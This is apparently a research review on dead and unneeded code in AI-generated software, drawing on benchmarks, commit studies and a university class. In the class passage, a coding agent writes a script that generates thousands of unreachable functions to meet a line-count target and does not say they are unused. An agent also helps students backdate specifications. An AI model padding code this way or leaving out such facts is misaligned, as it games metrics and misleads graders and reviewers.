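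General requests for quality may do less than specific ones. Kadam gave four models an instruction that named the desired quality, such as maintainability, and allowed one attempt per task. With the instruction, code from all four models had more maintainability issues detected by SonarQube, an increase of 4.0 to 7.1 per 1,000 lines. The programs were also 9% to 14% longer. This seems to conflict with the SlopCodeBench result, but the tasks and measures differ, and the anti-slop prompt named particular patterns to avoid. Nobody has compared the two kinds of instruction on the same tasks.

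Repeated requests to improve a program can also make it less secure. Kadam cites an experiment in which GPT-4o repeatedly revised ten secure programs, and critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. In another experiment he cites, a static analyser screened each revision, but more programs became less secure over time because its rules did not detect when a revision removed a protective check.

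### Which techniques held up

Kadam compared techniques for producing cleaner code with the baseline described earlier, which samples several programs and picks the best partly by their analyser warnings. The table shows his results for Claude Opus 5.5. The single attempt used one call or agent run per task, and the other methods used four.

| Technique | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | DeepSWE tasks solved |
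|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 21.4 | 75.2% |
| Best of four attempts | 15.3 | 71.9% |
| Quality instruction | 20.0 | 71.8% |
| Plan before coding | 18.7 | 68.2% |
| Analyser feedback | 7.8 | 66.2% |
| Self-criticism and revision | 20.5 | 68.5% |
| Separate reviewer | 17.8 | 76.6% |
| Retrieved style guides and examples | 17.3 | 67.0% |

Every technique produced fewer issues than a single attempt, but only analyser feedback beat the best of four attempts. This also held for the other three models in the main comparison. On measures that the ranking did not use, such as complexity, judges' scores and security tests, the baseline matched or beat each of the other techniques in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. People who rated a sample of the programs saw little difference between any technique and the baseline.

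For all four models, analyser feedback removed 61% to 64% of the issues that a single attempt produced. With Opus 5.5, it also lowered the DeepSWE solve rate by 8.9 percentage points compared with a single attempt, while planning, self-criticism and retrieval lowered it by 6.7 to 8.1 points. These drops were larger than the margin of error. For the other three models, no technique changed the solve rate by more than the margin of error.

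Fine-tuning had mixed effects as well. Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models by reinforcement learning, rewarding programs that passed the tests and triggered no warnings. The best of four attempts from the trained models had about half as many issues per 1,000 lines as a single attempt from the original models. HumanEval+ scores fell by 7.7 points for one model and rose by 3.7 for the other, though the rise was within the margin of error.

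Kadam then tested 66 published techniques on one of the Gemma models. Of these, 51 did better than a single attempt on the quality each was meant to improve, but only one beat repeated sampling by more than the margin of error, and about that many would do so by chance. Sampling several programs and choosing well is therefore a strong alternative to more elaborate methods. However, this approach may still favour programs that satisfy the analyser, and its HumanEval+ score fell for both Gemma models as the number of samples grew.

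### Separating dead code from other redundancy

Each of these experiments could measure dead code with some additional analysis:

| Experiment | What it counts now | What would isolate dead code |
|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench | flagged or duplicated lines | separate counts for rules on unused and unreachable code, and the share of lines that can be deleted at each checkpoint with every test still passing |
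| RepoReuse | existing functions that the agent reimplements | whether any code still calls the old version |
| Patel and colleagues' experiment | later success on human and agent code | a third version of the code, with the agent's dead code removed |
| Kadam's comparison | all maintainability issues together | counts by rule, for passing programs only, before and after each technique |

The third version in Patel and colleagues' experiment would be the most informative, because it would test whether dead code itself makes later work harder. Researchers would take the agent's first version, remove only code that is certainly unreachable or unused, and give the same model the same later tasks. If the model solved more tasks than it did with the dead code left in, the dead code would be responsible for the difference. Researchers would have to run each task several times, because an effect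 of one or two points would be easy to miss with a single run.

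## Dead code in real projects

In the experiments so far, researchers set the tasks and knew who had written each line. In a real project, developers decide what to give an AI tool, edit its code and discard some of it. Researchers have studied the code that remains through commits (recorded changes to a project), pull requests (proposals to merge changes) and developers' accounts.

### Problems that developers attribute to AI tools

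In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) sorted problems in AI-generated code into 87 types. To find these problems, they searched GitHub for commits from January 2022 to October 2025 whose messages described fixing a problem introduced by an AI tool, such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". They also read 299 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub and interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools.

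The search matched 914 commits, of which 230 clearly fixed a problem in AI-generated code. Another 485 did not, for example because the AI tool had reported the problem instead of causing it. The rest were duplicates or no longer accessible. In the conversations, 453 exchanges contained a coding mistake that the user pointed out or ChatGPT apologised for.

The type closest to dead code is "duplicated/unneeded code", which makes up about 3% of all the problems:

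| Problem | Commits | Exchanges with ChatGPT | Interviews | Relation to dead code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated or unneeded code | 7 | 9 | 10 | includes copies that the program uses |
| Performance problems of all types | 14 | 7 | 13 | mostly unnecessary computation or data |
| Missing handling of unusual cases | 13 | 25 | 6 | the opposite problem, a check that should be there |

In one commit, a developer removed a statement that Copilot had written twice in a row. In one conversation, ChatGPT had rewritten a component that the project already contained. The repeated statement is removable, but the rewritten component may be in use, and Tufano and colleagues don't count these two kinds of duplication separately. The performance problems include wasted work whose result the program still uses, such as a tool that scanned a whole project when it needed only the web pages. None of the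 87 types specifically covers unreachable code.

Developers blamed AI tools more often for missing checks than for unneeded code, but this could happen even if unneeded code were much more common. A missing check can crash a program, so somebody has to fix it, while an unneeded check usually causes no failure. A commit enters the sample only if a developer notices the problem, knows that an AI tool caused it, fixes it and names the tool in the message, so a commit that deletes an unused function with the message "clean up" would not appear.

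Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that they miss such silent fixes, and differences between their sources suggest that this matters. Duplicated or unneeded code was the problem in only 3% of the 230 commits, but half of the people interviewed mentioned it. Errors in the basic approach to a task appeared in 54 exchanges with ChatGPT but only seven commits, probably because developers rarely commit code that is obviously wrong. These counts show that developers encounter unneeded code, but not how much of it AI tools write.

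### Unused code in commits by AI tools

A better way to measure this is to check AI-written commits whether or not anyone complained about them. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) did this for 302,579 commits in 6,299 GitHub repositories. Each commit carried an explicit trace of one of five AI tools. They ran static analysers on the files before and after each commit, and counted a problem as new if it appeared only afterwards, on a line the commit had changed.

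Three of the most common rules concern unused code:

| Finding | Language | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unused variable or parameter | JavaScript and TypeScript | 28,272 |
| Unused argument | Python | 24,357 |
| Unused import | Python | 17,376 |

These total 70,005 findings, about 14% of all the new problems and 23 for every 100 commits. They are concentrated in relatively few commits, since only 9.1% introduced a problem of any kind. The full number of unused-code findings is probably higher, because the published lists cover only the most frequent rules. However, an unused argument can't always be removed, because a framework may call a function with three arguments even if the function needs only two.

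AI tools also remove such code. The same commits eliminated 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, though Liu and colleagues don't give separate figures for unused code. The method slightly favours removals, because it counts a new problem only if it is on a changed line and does not require this of removed ones. Of all the problems introduced, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project. Some disappear quickly, such as an unused variable that Claude added to the PDF editor Stirling-PDF, which a maintainer deleted the next day in a commit titled "Fix TypeScript linting error".

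Liu and colleagues did not compare these commits with human ones because they could not be sure which commits were free of AI help. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, tried to avoid this problem by using older code for comparison. They found AI-generated functions and files through comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", then matched each one with code of similar length, in the same language and repository, from before the first sign of AI use there.

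The analyser CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of the AI-generated code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of the human code. Alerts for dead code and unused assignments were the most common in both groups, making up 44.6% of the AI alerts and 51.0% of the human ones. That works out to roughly 4.5 such alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-generated code and 6.9 per 1,000 lines of human code, or about 50% more in the human code.

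This is the most direct field comparison of dead code, but it doesn't compare models with people, because developers had chosen and often edited the AI-generated code before committing it. They had also labelled it, which many developers don't do. Some labels were wrong, since only 87 of the 100 functions that Mao and colleagues checked were AI-generated.

### Functions that developers later removed

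If developers delete a function soon after an agent adds it, the project may not have needed it. In *What to Cut?*, Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026) followed 12,343 Python functions that agents had added in 1,664 pull requests, all eventually merged. They used a tool that detects renamed and moved functions, so that these would not count as deleted.

Developers or agents deleted 323 of the agent-written functions (2.6%) before the merge. About three quarters of the pull requests had no revisions, and in the rest, 9.9% of the functions were deleted. Some of the deleted functions may have been useful when the agent wrote them, since requirements and designs can change during review. Some unneeded functions may also have been merged. Watanabe and colleagues had no human pull requests for comparison.

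It was hard to predict which functions would be deleted. GPT-4o, given only a function's code, identified 2.6% of the functions that developers or agents later deleted. It predicted that one of them would survive because the code was readable and followed good practice. But a well-written function can still have no use in the project, and nobody can tell that from its code alone. A statistical model trained on features such as length and name identified 82.5% of the deleted functions, but about 19 out of 20 functions it flagged were not deleted.

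Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that later commits removed 7.33% of the functions and classes that agents had added, compared with 4.10% of those that people had added. The median time to removal was three days for agents' code and 34 days for people's. Pham and Ghaleb suggest that this is partly because agents do more work on documentation and tests, which change often. They identified removals by searching the patches for the text of definitions, so they could have counted renamed functions as removed.

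Studies of individual lines suggest the opposite. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compares agent and human lines within the same repositories, counting each pull request once. Developers changed agents' lines at a rate about 17% lower than the rate for human lines. In the first two weeks, the overall rates were almost the same, but the rate varied between agents. Developers had changed 12.0% of Devin's lines, 8.3% of lines from agents that work under closer human supervision, and 9.6% of human lines.

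Projects often contain generated files and copies of other people's libraries, and whether these were counted affected the results much more than whether a person or an agent wrote the code. They made up 34.1% of the human lines and under 4% of the agent lines. Including them raised the share of human lines that later changed from 30.1% to 50.3%, which would have made agents' code look far more stable than people's.

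Reviewers seldom reject a pull request because it adds or changes too much. Of 600 rejected agent pull requests in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), 24 (4%) were rejected as unwanted features, a category that includes excessive or unnecessary changes. This figure is not an estimate of how often agents write unneeded code, because a reviewer who finds a few needless lines in a useful change can ask for a revision or ignore them.

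### Repeated functions and differences between agents

In RepoReuse, agents often rewrote functions that a library already had, and they may do the same in real projects. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python framework for building agents. A model converted each function into a list of numbers that represents what it does. The researchers then compared every new function with all the existing ones and scored each pull request by the highest similarity they found.

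The average similarity score was 0.29 for agents' pull requests and 0.15 for people's, out of a maximum of 1. A pull request with more new functions has more chances to score high, which could explain part of the gap. Like the RepoReuse measure, the score doesn't show whether anything still uses the older function. Reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests were, if anything, slightly more positive than those on people's.

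By contrast, Mao and colleagues found that duplicated lines made up 27.57% of the human code and 14.29% of the AI-generated code. The two results are compatible if people tend to copy and paste, while agents write the same function again in different words. A tool that looks for matching text would then miss many of the agents' duplicates.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) is the largest comparison of agents. It covers 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and follows the merged ones for 90 days. Kraishan did not measure unused code, and the closest measures are how many branches the new code contains and whether developers later changed or reverted it.

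| Author | Median lines changed | Merged pull requests that developers reverted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% |
| People | 52 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain, and in opposite directions, so an average for all agents would hide the differences. Claude Code wrote the most branches, at 6.3 branching keywords per 100 added lines, and typically nested its code four levels deep instead of three. The extra branches may include more unneeded guards, but the count doesn't distinguish them from useful ones.

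Claude Code's pull requests also had the fewest follow-up commits for their size, with a median of 0.5 per 100 changed lines compared with 5.3 for people's. Most of this gap exists because Claude Code's pull requests were much larger, since the raw number of follow-up commits was only slightly lower. Even a small number of later edits would not show that the code has little dead code, because developers have no reason to edit a function that never runs.

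### A class that had to write 100,000 lines

In *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026), the score rewarded dead code, whereas in most of the evidence so far dead code survived because it didn't affect the score. Eighteen pairs of students in a university course on AI-assisted development had one week, from 29 September to 6 October 2026, to build an application with coding agents. The assignment counted for 30% of the grade. The application needed at least 100,000 lines of code, excluding outside libraries, documentation and data. Students also had to record every prompt and write a specification before each part of the code.

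The median project had 11,115 lines. Three reached the target, and all three contained generated code that the application never used:

| Project | Lines counted | Filler, with the scripts that wrote it | Lines left |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeliveryFast | 137,733 | 136,991 (99.5%) | 742 |
| Trim | 201,848 | 195,137 (97%) | 6,711 |
| UmbraTrail | 196,302 | 67,850 (35%) | 128,452 |

Filler made up just over half of the 780,614 lines that the whole class delivered. Only UmbraTrail would have met the target without it.

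In DeliveryFast, a script wrote seven files with 3,999 functions each, along with a list of 24,999 entries. Each function returned a piece of a web page, but all of them were unreachable because nothing in the application called them. A student had asked the agent, "I need 100k lines of code. What do I have to do?" The agent replied that writing so much by hand was not feasible, suggested generating it automatically and wrote the script. When the student asked again, the agent increased the number of functions per file from 1,500 to 4,000. It did not mention that the application would never use them.

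Trim's filler consisted of 13,000 tests that did not test the application. One of them checked that 179 is at most 1,000. These tests run whenever the suite runs and always pass, so they are closer to unused computation than to unreachable code. A coverage tool would count their lines as executed, and they would also raise the number of passing tests. The commit message described the result as an "absurd increase in the metrics" and named Google's Antigravity as the agent, but the team recorded no sessions, so it is unclear who proposed adding the tests.

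The game UmbraTrail had 920 content files, produced from a few templates, that no part of the game loaded. The day before the students committed these files, the agent warned that adding numbered files just to reach the target would be "artificial inflation to deceive the academic metric". The session that produced the files is missing.

The same team also falsified its commit history. A student asked the agent for specifications dated from the first day of the project, and the team then replaced the original history, which had 39 commits and no specifications, with one of 75 commits, 22 of which added specifications. Pinto and colleagues discovered this through GitHub's separate activity log.

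Asking for more lines did not always lead to filler. One team asked for code "in more lines" and another for "rich business methods" to reach the target, and neither ended up with templated or unused code. A third told its agent that the size had to come from real features, and its project reached 79,741 lines. The target gave students a reason to pad their code, and agents made padding easy. But the class explicitly rewarded length, so its projects can't show how often agents write unused code when nobody wants more lines.

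### False alarms in the same class

Pinto and colleagues searched all 18 projects automatically for the filler. One check began with each application's starting files, followed every import from file to file, and flagged any code file it never reached. It flagged files in 17 projects. The researchers inspected the candidates and found that all those outside the three projects with filler were legitimate.

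Some of the flagged files were entry points that a framework loads automatically. A web framework may turn every file in a certain folder into a page, even though the project's own code never imports those files. Other flagged files were database migrations, which are scripts that change the structure of a database when a new version is installed. A separate check flagged tests in 11 projects because they didn't import the application. Many of these may still test the application, since a test can send requests to it while it's running, as a browser would.

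The automatic check alone would have reported unreachable files in 94% of the projects, but the researchers confirmed unused generated code in 17%. An automated count therefore needs a list of the ways each framework can start code, and someone has to inspect a sample of the results. Anyone reporting the count should also state what share of the sample was dead.

False alarms are less common for some kinds of dead code. When Liu and colleagues inspected 99 of their tool's findings, about 86% were real problems. Many of their rules concern a single function, so the tool can apply them without analyzing the rest of the project.

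Pinto and colleagues reduced the risk by counting lines as filler only if the application didn't use them and they repeated a pattern found elsewhere in the project. They then added the scripts that had generated the filler. The two-part rule would miss more varied filler and ordinary leftover functions that appear only once. It detected an attempt to inflate the count, but the lack of confirmed cases in the other 15 projects doesn't mean they had no dead code.

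### Authorship, earlier rates and future use

Repositories rarely record who wrote each line. Developers can paste code from a chatbot or turn off an agent's signature, and a commit signed by an agent can include human edits. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), which follows agents' code after developers merge it, warns that hidden AI help in the "human" group can make the two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose that AI-generated code has $a$ unused statements per 1,000 lines, human code has $h$, and a share $u$ of the supposedly human code came from AI. The measured difference is then

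$$a - \big[(1-u)h + ua\big] = (1-u)(a-h).$$

If the true figures are 10 and 6 and a quarter of the "human" code is AI-generated, the measured difference is 3 instead of 4.

This assumes that hidden AI code resembles disclosed AI code, which may not be true. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compares human and agent pull requests for files that configure servers and networks. Within the same repositories, developers merged requests from disclosed agents 8.4 percentage points less often than human ones, but requests from undisclosed agents only 2.1 points less often. Research based on disclosed commits may therefore not represent agents' code as a whole.

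It is also unclear how much dead code these projects would contain without AI tools. Most of the human pull requests in these comparisons date from 2025, when many developers already used AI. The older code in Mao and colleagues' comparison avoids that problem, but developers wrote it at another stage of the project and perhaps for different tasks. A better baseline would come from measuring dead code in the same projects at regular intervals, using one definition and starting several years before AI tools became common. Other changes during those years, such as stricter automatic checks, could still affect the trend.

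Code that nothing uses today may be meant for later use. A developer may add a function in one pull request and the code that calls it in the next. Researchers could follow each unused function for a year and record whether the project starts to call it, deletes it or leaves it alone. A later call would suggest that the developer had planned to use the function. But deletion could mean that the function was never needed or that the plans changed, and the repository often doesn't record which.
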